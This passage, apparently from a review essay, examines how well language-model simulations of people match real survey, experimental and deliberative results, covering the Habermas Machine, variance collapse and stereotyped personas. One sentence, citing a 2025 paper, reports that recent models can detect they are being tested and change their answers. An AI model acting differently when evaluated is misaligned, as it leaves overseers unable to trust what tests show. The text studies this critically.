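Critics can also question the premise that nobody would have taken part in a real procedure. It is plainly true for a million contested chatbot replies, but less clear for a town's traffic policy. Lazar and Manuali themselves consider voters' unwillingness to spend time on deliberation a major obstacle. But *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites a 2010 study by Neblo and colleagues, who found that willingness to deliberate is more widespread than people commonly assume and traced it to dissatisfaction with how little discussion ordinary politics involves. Where people would take part if invited, a cheap simulation may lead organizers not to invite them.

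### Raising arguments without reporting opinions

Giving simulated people a smaller role avoids much of this dispute because the outcome is not treated as authoritative. Jang and colleagues found that their personas neither matched survey opinion nor changed their views as a real panel did, and they advise against using such simulations to stand in for the public in policy decisions. They leave open using them to bring out arguments and perspectives on a contested question for people to inspect. Their simulated participants gave varied reasons on both sides, and gave more of them as the debate went on.

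A model needs less accurate information about a population to produce useful objections than to estimate how many people hold them. Suppose that in a simulated debate on a congestion charge, a nurse objects that no buses run when she finishes work at four in the morning. A councillor can look up the bus timetable and judge the objection on its merits, even if the model would give wrong estimates of how many nurses there are or how most of them would vote. If the simulation's output is instead that 70% of nurses oppose the charge, the councillor can check that only by asking nurses.

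Accuracy still matters to some extent. If the councillor reads the objection as the one night workers care about most, the councillor is relying on the simulation to represent night workers accurately. Jang and colleagues say that using simulated discussion to bring out social perspectives requires evidence that the generated arguments reflect those perspectives. They could not provide that evidence because their surveys recorded which option people chose but not why. They call for benchmarks for the diversity of human perspectives, separate from those for opinion shares and changes of mind.

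Such a benchmark would have to start with reasons that real people gave in their own words before anyone saw the simulation's output. Suppose residents give 40 distinct reasons for or against the charge and the simulated debate raises 30 of them. That is 75% coverage, but if the ten missing reasons all came from night workers, the simulation has failed the people the exercise was most likely to overlook. A second check would ask night workers whether they recognise the reasons the model attributed to them. A third would compare the debate with a list of arguments on both sides that the same model writes when simply asked for one. Jang and colleagues found that discussions were of much the same quality when participants never heard one another, so the debate may add little to the list.

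Simulated participants may miss rare but important reasons. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that models summarise the most frequent content of a collection fairly well and are much worse at picking out the infrequent but informative parts. In a public consultation, those parts might be one brilliant idea, or a few people explaining that the policy would do them serious harm. A model that tends to overlook such contributions when summarising them may well also fail to produce them when simulating participants.

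*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two warnings that also apply to any such test. Models sometimes recall test material from their training text, and recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their answers. Recall does less damage here than in a survey simulation, because an argument recalled from a newspaper is still an argument somebody made. But it would inflate scores on well-publicised questions, and those scores would not show how well the model does on local ones.

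The output also has to be readable. A debate among six participants makes a long transcript, and repeated runs under different conditions multiply the amount to read. Jang and colleagues want readers to be able to see an overview of positions and reasons, trace how each participant's view developed, and compare runs.

*The Empty Chair* (2025) describes such a use in real policy discussions, where personas represent perspectives that nobody in the room holds. Its ethics section warns that organisers may stop looking for the missing people, that a persona may misrepresent those it portrays, and that a weak contribution could even lower participants' opinion of the view it was meant to support. Neuman similarly suggests that policymakers could use simulations, once validated against human answers, to anticipate objections and notice who would bear an unequal burden. He adds that the affected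 people must still be able to correct what the model says about them.

Lazar and Manuali question how useful such help is. They expect open debate to produce a wide enough range of proposals anyway, and they see conflicting interests as the real obstacle to agreement. That seems right for a national argument about taxes, but a list of overlooked objections could be more useful on a small question that gets no public debate, such as a single line in a chatbot's content policy. Lazar and Manuali would confine language models to the informal side of public life, where people look for information and talk to one another before any official decision. There, models could translate official documents or filter social media in ways that discourage extremism.

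### Mediating among real people

AI can also help real people deliberate. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024. It works with small groups on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and goes through these steps:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. One language model drafts many candidate statements meant to express the group's common ground.
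3. A second model predicts, from each participant's written opinion, how that person would rank the candidates. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the leading statements.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves, and write critiques of the winner.
5. The machine drafts and selects revised statements in the same way. The participants rank those too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

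A round on one question takes about fifteen minutes. The third step is a small simulated election among the participants. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, this step mattered most for how well people liked the result. Real people check this simulation sooner than they would check Leike's simulated mini-public. The model uses what a person has just written to predict only how that person would rank a few drafts. Within minutes, the person ranks the leading drafts and can object in writing.

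The experiments involved 5,734 United Kingdom residents in 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the machine's statements. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than their proportion of the group. The researchers found similar results in a demographically representative sample.

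These results answer part of the objection from participation, since people wrote, voted and objected for themselves. But participants did not have to face one another, which Lazar and Manuali consider important. They suspect that people compromise more readily in person, and that almost any method would look good with participants who have little at stake and no party to answer to. They also warn that a statement may win support because it is vague enough to hide a disagreement, though vagueness less easily explains why participants' own positions changed in the experiments.

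The machine's goal is also modest. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. The machine's statements are proposals that people may revise or reject, and it is not meant to make binding policy by itself. Endorsing one therefore falls far short of the agreement that Habermas or Scanlon had in mind. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus, and that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views together. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for.

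AI mediation also has to attract participants. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show them what such a system produces, so it measured only their expectations of AI mediation.

Taiwan has used AI for an even narrower task. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of them deepfakes. It then chose 447 people to match the wider population, and they met online in groups of about ten. Tang describes the AI in each room as "an enhanced chess clock with manners". It displayed transcripts, summarised, prompted quiet participants and limited interruptions to five seconds. Tang says an idea went forward only if its supporters could convince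 the rest of their table, so people did all the persuading.

*Habermolt* (2026) moves the other way, presenting a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, who no longer need to write and rank at every step. The agents are not supposed to hold perspectives of their own, and the collective result is designed to change as users' views change. The gym comparison seems to count against Habermolt, but Tang mentions it as a prominent example of the "playgrounds or kindergartens" for groups of AI agents that Tang's collaborators study. Whether the objection applies depends on how often users come back to read what their agent has said for them, and whether they correct it.

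## How closely simulated answers match real survey results

Almost every use of simulated people, from Leike's contest button to a list of overlooked objections, relies on a model answering roughly as people of a given description would. Researchers usually test this by giving a model questions that real people have already answered. The model may have to predict a group's average answer, how a message changes that average, or one person's answer. Doing well at one of these tasks is weak evidence that a model will do well at the others.

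### American voters

Argyle and colleagues tested silicon sampling with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and several large surveys of Americans. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each survey participant and had the model continue it. One simulated participant was a young, upper-class white man who called himself conservative and a strong Republican. When asked for four words that typically describe supporters of the Democratic Party, the model gave "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist".

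Argyle and colleagues then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 such lists, some from GPT-3 and some from the original participants. The judges attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-3's lists were believable, but a set of believable lists can still contain different answers in the wrong proportions.

Two further studies came closer to testing the proportions. One simulated how people voted, using backstories from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. The other gave the model eleven of a respondent's answers and asked it for a twelfth. Argyle and colleagues found that demographics, attitudes and reported behaviour were related in the same ways in the simulated and human data. They concluded that researchers studying US politics could explore hypotheses on simulated respondents before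 paying for human ones. They did not claim that the model could simulate a specific individual, and they wanted repeated support across data sources, measures and groups before anyone relied on the model.

US voting is a favourable case for simulation, because party loyalty largely determines how most Americans vote and there is an enormous amount of English text about US elections. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They found that models' opinions cluster around those of younger, liberal people in rich Western democracies, according to the summary in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026). This does not directly contradict Argyle and colleagues, because a skewed default outlook does no harm if a persona fully replaces it. But if the default still influences the answers,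 simulations should get worse for people whose views are further from that cluster.

### The direction and the size of an effect

A survey experiment randomly gives people different versions of a text and compares their answers. Suppose 60% of residents support the congestion charge, and 64% do after reading that the money would pay for buses, so the message has an effect of 4 points. If support among a model's simulated residents goes from 80% to 88%, the model overstates support by at least 20 points in both versions and doubles the size of the effect, but it gets the direction right. Any error that is the same in both versions cancels out, so a model can predict effects well while getting the levels of support wrong.

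*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as fictional participants and predicted the effects by comparing its answers across the versions of each text. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier working paper on the project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 over 476 effects.

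Correlation does not depend on scale. If three messages really move support by 2, 4 and 6 points, predictions of 4, 8 and 12 correlate with them perfectly. GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, as Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the study. A researcher could use them to pick the more persuasive of two messages, but not to judge whether the difference was large enough to matter. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, according to the German newspaper taz in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* (2026), and Bickley notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones beat either alone. On a further 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the model's correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

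GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate at predicting how messages changed the views of white and Republican samples. This is unexpected if models lean towards the views of young liberals, but predicting a change in a group's views is a different task from predicting its existing views.

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran 156 psychology experiments from leading journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but here too the effects were consistently larger than in people. They reproduced only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, such as when a message persuades bus passengers but annoys drivers. A simulated mini-public depends heavily on such interactions, since its members are supposed to respond differently to the same argument.

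In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) simulated the public goods game, a laboratory exercise in cooperation, with groups of three or four copies of GPT-4o-mini. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot, by 1.6 in these simulations, and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. With four players, each dollar a player puts in returns only 40 cents to that player but $1.60 to the group as a whole.

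Sreedhar and colleagues' simulated players changed their giving in the same direction as real people in three kinds of comparison. In one experiment, people gave 60% of their money when the researchers called the game the "Teamwork Game" and 40% when they called it the "Taxation Game", while simulated players gave more than 60% and less than 40%. Letting players see one another's contributions raised giving by 6 percentage points in a review of 71 human studies, and by 25 points in the simulation, from about 35% to about 60%. In another experiment, both real and simulated rich players gave less when the others were poorer than when everyone was equally rich. The simulated figures for the first two kinds of comparison are rough, because each comparison used only five or ten games.

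The simulation matches human behavior less well in the repeated game. Sreedhar and colleagues note that people's contributions fall from round to round until they are close to zero. Over five simulated rounds, contributions fell from 75% to 55% in the "Teamwork Game" but rose from 30% to 45% in the "Taxation Game". The researchers interpret this as the effect of the name wearing off, as it does in other games. But average giving stayed near half, so the simulation did not reproduce the decline, which is the best-known feature of the repeated game.

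### Scores on a common scale

Separate studies use different questions, models and measures, which makes them hard to compare. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, put 20 datasets into one format and tested 45 models on them. The datasets cover opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries. The score compares a model's prediction with the assumption that every answer is equally popular:

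S = 100 × (1 − distance(P, Q) / distance(P, U))

P is the human distribution of answers, Q is the model's prediction, and U is the uniform distribution. On a yes-or-no question, the distance is simply the gap in percentage points. If 80% of residents support the charge, the uniform guess of 50% is 30 points off. A model that predicts 68% is 12 points off and scores 60. A model that predicts 40% is 40 points off and scores below zero. (In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down on questions where people split evenly.)

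The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. On the congestion charge, that would mean predicting about 62% support when actual support is 80%. Most of the models scored under 20, and ten scored below zero. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores rose with model size, so newer ones may well do better. Giving models more time to reason did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.46. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because step-by-step reasoning is more rational than the rules of thumb people use.

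Models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes, including those from Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries. They did worse at predicting choices, such as which gamble people take or whom they would save in a moral dilemma. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, even the leading models often did worse than a guess that spreads answers evenly across the options. Hu and colleagues think training a model to be a well-behaved assistant may make it bad at answering as people with unpleasant or eccentric views. An accurate simulation of a public has to include such people.

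Prompting for a specific group made the predictions worse. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, and on these the loss was 9.91 points for groups defined by religiosity, 4.97 for political groups and 1.24 for gender. Because of that choice, these losses are probably near the upper limit. But religious and political differences are prominent in most disputes that someone would want to simulate a mini-public for.

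Hu and colleagues also compared 13 raw models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The benefit shrank steadily as opinion became more divided, and on the most divided questions tuning made predictions worse. Their explanation is that a raw model learns to give some probability to everything people write, while training on human ratings rewards concentrating on one well-liked answer. This limits the value of tuning for simulating deliberative procedures, which people rarely need for questions on which almost everyone agrees.

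In SimBench, Hu and colleagues described a group to the tuned models and had them state what percentage of the group would choose each answer, because this was far more accurate than reading the models' own answer probabilities. Their scores therefore measure how well a model can forecast a group. Silicon sampling, in which each simulated persona answers for itself, may do worse.

### Individuals in Taiwan and Singapore

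A forecast can match a group's average and be wrong about most of its members. Ku and colleagues therefore tested predictions about individuals, using a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after the elections of January 2024. They gave a model each respondent's demographic profile and answers to 28 questions, along with the overall distribution of answers to 14 other questions. The model then predicted the respondent's answers to those 14.

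Always choosing the most common answer would be right 46.6% of the time. Qwen3.5, the best of three language models, was right 52.1% of the time. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, reached 58.3% after training on the answers of about 960 other respondents. Ku and colleagues emphasise that a language model with no such training came within about 6 points of the forest, or 90% of its accuracy. But always choosing the most common answer already gives about 80% of the forest's accuracy. The forest improved on that baseline by 11.7 points and Qwen3.5 by 5.5, a little under half as much.

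A simpler statistical model that used only demographic attributes scored 47.0%, barely above the baseline. In this survey, then, these attributes were of very little use for predicting an individual's answers, and even an excellent language model would get little useful information from a persona based only on them.

Accuracy also varied greatly between questions, as these examples show. The middle column averages the three language models.

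| Question | Language models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| How well the government handled COVID-19 | 62.7% | 65.8% |
| Whether the economy will improve next year | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| How much the respondent likes the Democratic Progressive Party (0 to 10) | 29.5% | 40.8% |
| Independence or unification with China (0 to 10) | 23.3% | 56.1% |

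The 67% that Ku and colleagues give for partisan attitudes comes from the welfare question alone. The models did well on it because the profile included the respondent's party, which strongly predicts the answer. Rating a party from 0 to 10 also measures partisan attitudes, but matching the exact answer is much harder with eleven options than with five.

The number of options cannot explain the result on independence, because the forest got 56% on the same scale. The models had also seen each respondent's answers about national identity and about how fast to move towards independence or unification. Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models evasive on a sensitive subject, but their own test gave mixed results. When they removed the models' tendency to refuse requests, accuracy on this question rose from 12.0% to 18.5% for Gemma 3 but fell from 28.2% to 18.6% for gpt-oss.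 The models did worst on the main dividing line in Taiwanese politics, which has no close American equivalent.

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to imitate 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, based on 14 attributes of each person, including age, religion, ethnicity, job and home language. Across 27 questions on immigration and morality, the simulated averages differed from the real averages by about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. Each simulated respondent gave the same answer as the person it was based on only about 40% of the time.

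The errors were systematic. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), real Singaporeans averaged 1.24 on whether immigrants fill important jobs, while the simulated ones averaged 2.00, meaning virtually all of them agreed. On a ten-point scale of how justifiable divorce is, the real average was 4.14 and the simulated one about 6. Real respondents were more forgiving of benefits fraud, averaging 2.51, while the simulated ones all gave it the minimum of 1. Overall, the simulated Singaporeans were more liberal about private life than the real ones and stricter about dishonesty. Their views resembled those of an educated professional more than those of a cross-section of the country, although we can't tell from the survey alone where the model got them.

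Lam and colleagues also cite a Singaporean study by Tan and colleagues (2026), in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* reviews research in which accuracy on attitudes is typically highest in Western, English-speaking and richer countries. Exceptions include the good results on Afrobarometer, and Ku and colleagues consider their Taiwanese figures broadly comparable to English-language ones. Accuracy probably also depends on how much has been written about a question.

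Some researchers try to improve accuracy for individuals by building "digital twins", simulations of specific real people based on much richer information. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that these also do not yet reproduce the views of the people they copy.

### When the answer is in the training text

A model could match a survey because its training text contained the results. Survey organisations publish tables, newspapers report the headline figures, and researchers post the full data online. Psychology textbooks describe famous experiments and their results. Recalling published figures will make a model look like an accurate simulator, but recall doesn't help with questions nobody has polled, and those are the only ones where a simulation is much use.

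Changing the format of the question does not rule out the possibility that a model is remembering published results. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the risk but say that asking for a whole distribution of answers largely reduces it. That seems optimistic for opinion surveys, whose published tables report exactly such distributions. They also found a correlation of 0.94 across eight models between SimBench scores and a test of general knowledge, but more knowledgeable models might understand people better or might remember more surveys. Ku and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to this problem. Their prompts already contained the overall distributions, so a model could only gain an advantage by remembering individual respondents.

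A better check uses results that were not public when the model's training ended, so the model could not be recalling them. Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at experiments that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, and the correlations remained high. Sreedhar and colleagues report that the correlation for unpublished studies was 0.90 in the earlier version of the work. TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses* (2026) describes another study, in which GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of 600 people's answers to personality questions before any of them had responded.

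Sreedhar and colleagues instead tested a combination of effects from separate experiments. They took sentences that had made people more or less generous in another game and showed them to simulated players of the public goods game. Players who read "we are family" gave about 65% of their money, and those who read "I want to profit" gave about 30%. The model could not have copied this result from one paper, but the test is easy to pass because anyone could guess the direction of the effect from the sentences. The sizes of the effects also couldn't be compared with human results, because no human experiment had used the same combination.

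Unpublished experiments vary in how novel they are. One on vaccine messages may closely resemble dozens of published ones, and a model can do well on it by generalising from those. Lehr and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success in predicting highly novel data. They used an older model, so later ones may do better. The degree of novelty still matters for hypothetical procedures, which may ask questions very unlike any in the survey archives, such as how to share the gains from a technology that does not exist yet.

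### Polls without respondents

Bickley writes that people in polling, market research and public consultation are increasingly discussing synthetic respondents as a faster and cheaper way to test ideas. Critics warn that presenting the results as real public opinion could damage trust in polls. The evidence on experiments gives fairly good support for using simulations to choose between two slogans, which requires only a ranking. Using them to estimate whether most people support a new tax is riskier, because the errors in Singapore were large enough to turn a minority into a majority on a closely divided question.

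An election can publicly test a synthetic poll if the firm publishes its figure before the vote. But elections also attract many ordinary polls, which a simulation can draw on through its prompt or its training, and party loyalty explains much of how people vote. Calling an election correctly is therefore weak evidence that a synthetic poll would be accurate about a tax that nobody has yet debated.

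Synthetic polls could also make later simulations harder to check. The newspaper taz quotes the sociologist Josef Brüderl of LMU Munich, who fears a degenerative process in which results from synthetic data feed into the next generation of synthetic data. If a newspaper reports a simulated 70% in favour of a tax, a model trained on that report may later give 70% as well, and that agreement would not be evidence of what the public thinks.

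## Whether simulated people differ from one another as real people do

A simulation can match a survey's averages without containing a realistic mix of people. If half a town rates a proposal at 20 out of 100 and the other half at 100, a thousand copies of one resident who rates it at 60 would give the same average. Variance collapse occurs when simulated answers vary far less than the human answers they imitate. Flattening makes the members of a group look more alike than they are, in their reasons as well as their ratings. Caricature exaggerates the traits that people think typical of a group.

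These faults can offset one another in overall statistics. In an invented example, residents rate the congestion charge from 0 to 100, and half of them own cars. The real owners average 50 and the other residents 70, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. The simulated owners average 35 and the others 85, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. Both populations have an overall average of 60 and an overall standard deviation of about 27, so neither figure would reveal the faults. But the simulated owners dislike the charge more than the real ones do and disagree less among themselves.

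### What a narrow spread hides

The spread of opinion matters most when a decision depends on the people who object most. As a hypothetical example, suppose that people rate a proposed rule from 0 to 100, that their ratings are normally distributed around an average of 60, and that anyone who rates it below 20 rejects it. If the standard deviation is 25, a rating of 20 is 1.6 standard deviations below the average, and about 5.5% of people reject the rule. If the standard deviation is 10, a rating of 20 is 4 standard deviations below the average, and about 0.003% reject it, or one person in 32,000.

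| Standard deviation | Share who reject the rule | Chance that a panel of 100 includes anyone who does |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.5% | 99.6% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

The average rating is 60 in every case, so comparing averages would not reveal the difference in spread, and a majority vote would always pass the rule. But a procedure that lets the strongest objection decide, as Scanlon's test roughly does, would almost always find an objector when the spread is widest and almost never when it is narrowest. Real opinions seldom follow a bell curve, and a low rating is not by itself a reasonable objection in Scanlon's sense. Still, a simulation with too little spread could leave out objections that real people would raise.

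### Lost variation in an American survey

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, showed how much variation between people an early version of ChatGPT could lose. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo imitate 7,530 people who took part in the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020, using personas that listed attributes such as age, race, income, party and ideology. The model rated political, racial and religious groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), producing about 30 sets of ratings for each real respondent.

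Each simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, but this is a lenient test because one standard deviation is roughly 20 points on this scale. The simulated averages also put the groups in much the same order from least to most liked. The simulated ratings varied less than the real ones, especially for racial and religious groups.

The loss of variation would mislead anyone who planned a study from the simulated data. Political scientists measure partisan hostility as the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. The standard deviation of this gap was 31.4 points among real respondents and 16.1 among simulated ones. The simulation also exaggerated the change in the average gap since 2012, which was 12.5 points in the simulated data and 7.8 in the real data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a researcher would need 129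 people based on the real data but only 16 based on the simulated data.

Bisbee and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate how much a rating changes with one attribute when the other attributes stay the same. 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the real and simulated data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign, which is about 15% of all the coefficients. A simulation could therefore show warmth towards some group rising with income when it really falls. Argyle and colleagues' argument depends on these relationships between attributes and ratings, and GPT-3.5 got many of them wrong even on American politics.

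### A country's name in place of a person

Later work has found the same narrowness in models newer than GPT-3.5. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Chuyao Wang (2026) used the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries, to find where the variation in simulated answers comes from. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, answered 42 questions as 685 real respondents from each country. A full persona combined 20 attributes, including education, income, political orientation and household size.

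Within a country, the standard deviation of Qwen's answers was only 0.57 to 0.61 times that of real people's answers, close to the middle case in the table above. Qwen matched differences between countries better, but almost entirely because the prompt named the country. When the persona gave only gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (the median across questions was −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. The name alone also gave 0.52, while the full persona gave 0.44.

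The personas barely distinguished people from the same country. The correlation between a simulated person's answers and those of the real person behind the persona was about 0.03 within countries. An ordinary regression on five demographic attributes reached 0.21, so the attributes contained some information that the model did not use. When Chuyao Wang ran the simulation twice, 95% of the variation within countries came from the model's random sampling.

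Adding education, work and income to the persona lowered the correlation between countries. Chuyao Wang uses this result to answer the defence that the model sensibly relies on country because it may be the most informative part of the persona, arguing that a model using its information well would not become less accurate when given more. The country averages were also poor estimates. Averaging the figures of a country's neighbours, without a language model, came closer to the real level on 41 of the 42 questions.

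Some of the failure came from the format of the questions. The models seem to have got the direction of some numerical scales wrong. Stating in words what the ends of the scale meant raised the correlation for individuals from 0.01 to 0.08 on a subset of 22 questions, still well below what the regression achieved. Larger models may do better, but the result suggests that a simulated European assembly could have plausible country averages, with differences between Finns and Bulgarians, and still contain little real disagreement among the Finns.

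### Groups as outsiders see them

Caricature can make a simulated public look more divided than the real one. In Bisbee and colleagues' data, simulated Democrats felt warmer towards liberals and colder towards conservatives than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. These errors were 10 to 20 points on the feeling thermometer, even though the averages across both parties looked right. Opinions also varied less within each simulated party than within the real one. A debate among such personas would begin with two uniform camps and few people who might change sides.

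Free text has no average rating to compare, so it needs a different measure. In *CoMPosT* (2023), Cheng, Piccardi and Yang proposed two tests. Individuation checks whether one can tell a persona's text apart from what the model writes on the same topic without that persona. Exaggeration checks whether the text dwells on the persona's distinctive features at the expense of the topic. A text that passes the first test can still be a caricature, since overdoing a group's supposed traits makes the text easier to tell apart. Ku and colleagues summarise the paper's finding as a tendency to caricature minority groups.

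Angelina Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, asked GPT-4 to give thoughts on immigration as a person with impaired vision. GPT-4 replied that it could not fully see the crowds at the border, and so relied on sounds and on what others described. The question was about legal status, border security and family migration, and very few people, with or without impaired vision, form their views on those issues by looking at the crowds.

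Their explanation is that texts on the internet rarely record who wrote them. When a text does mention that someone is blind, Black or non-binary, the writer is often somebody else. A model that learns what usually accompanies the words "a person with impaired vision" may therefore learn what sighted people write about blind people. Similarly, people exaggerate how polarized others' attitudes are when they estimate them, according to evidence that Bisbee and colleagues cite.

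To test the explanation, Angelina Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and collected open-ended answers for 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check which set of answers four 2023 models' answers resembled more.

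On what it is like to have a given identity in America, the four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The simulated answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of them for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On questions where identity is merely relevant, such as immigration, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for white people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. The researchers suggest that the effect is strongest for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do; white Americans, for instance, seldom remark on their own race.

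An imitation of this kind can get a group's policy preferences wrong as well as its tone. Angelina Wang and colleagues point out that carers and relatives of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves have preferred accommodations and less stigma. In a simulated mini-public, an autistic member might therefore argue fluently for the carers' position. Replacing a label such as "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of real members of the group, though not all the way, and this can't be done for traits that names don't signal, such as impaired vision.

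They also found flattening, which they measured by comparing how varied the answers were within each group. For example, a model that writes as "a woman" may lose the differences between Black and white women. They see a drawback even in describing the persona by identity, because this treats identity as the reason people's answers differ. They do not extend the conclusions of their 2023 study to models trained on text that records the writer's identity.

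Simulations also caricature people outside politics. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate 9,249 Americans who had reported in a 2012 survey which of 17 kinds of music they liked. The simulated copies, 60 per person, liked too many kinds of music. The errors were not well explained by the researchers' expectation that models might do better for the wealthy, educated Westerners who supply much of the training text.

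Ma and colleagues also checked which musical genres simulated people tended to like together, and found the patterns badly distorted compared with real tastes. The simulation also exaggerated the associations of music with gender and race, made the associations with age too youthful, and reproduced outdated class distinctions. Musical taste matters little to a theory of justice, but it is a useful test because people have no obvious reason to hide it and developers have no obvious reason to train models to be cautious about it. Politeness or safety training therefore cannot easily account for all of the stereotyping.

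### Why the variation disappears

Models other than language models also lose variation. When Ku and colleagues predicted the answers of individual Taiwanese voters, the predictions of a trained random forest had, on average, 0.72 times the standard deviation of the real answers. The ratios for the three language models were 0.67, 0.84 and 0.85, though the population shares in their prompts may have helped preserve some variation. Ku and colleagues conclude that variance collapse comes partly from the task, since anyone predicting a person's answer from limited information will lean towards the typical answer.

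In a linear regression, the standard deviation of the predictions equals that of the real answers multiplied by the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.21, as in the European study, the predictions would keep only about a fifth of the real spread. A guess near the average is the best forecast for a person about whom little is known, so this narrower spread is not an error.

A simulated population needs to reproduce the differences between people, not just predict each person's likeliest answer. If most people in a group of a hundred favour a rule, a simulation that always gives the likeliest answer will simulate all of them as supporters. Sampling from the model's probabilities can preserve the opponents if those probabilities are accurate. The counter-finding shows that lost variation is a general problem of prediction, but it does not make a simulated population without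 that variation any more usable.

Angelina Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way models learn from text. The training measure, cross-entropy, penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the word that actually came next. They argue that this rewards the likeliest continuation and discourages a wide range of answers. But the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 70% of texts continue one way and 30% another, the best prediction is 70% and 30%, so a perfect predictor would keep all the variety. Actual models are imperfect, however, and can learn small subgroups badly because those subgroups contribute little to the total penalty.

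Hu and colleagues' results on instruction tuning and divisive questions suggest that later training may cause more of the loss of variation. Ku and colleagues removed the models' tendency to refuse requests, which had mixed effects here too. It raised the variation in gpt-oss's answers from 0.85 to 0.90 of the variation among real people, but lowered Gemma 3's from 0.67 to 0.45.

Raising a model's sampling temperature can widen the spread of answers, but it cannot match the added variation to the right people. Random draws that ignore the person may produce the right number of objectors to a rule while assigning the objections to people who have no reason to object. They also break up the combinations of answers that make up a recognisable outlook.

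### Comparing whole respondents

Kumagae and Kaneko designed the respondent coverage gap to detect that fault. It measures whether every real respondent has a close counterpart in the simulated population. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Represent each respondent by their answers to the same 100 questions.
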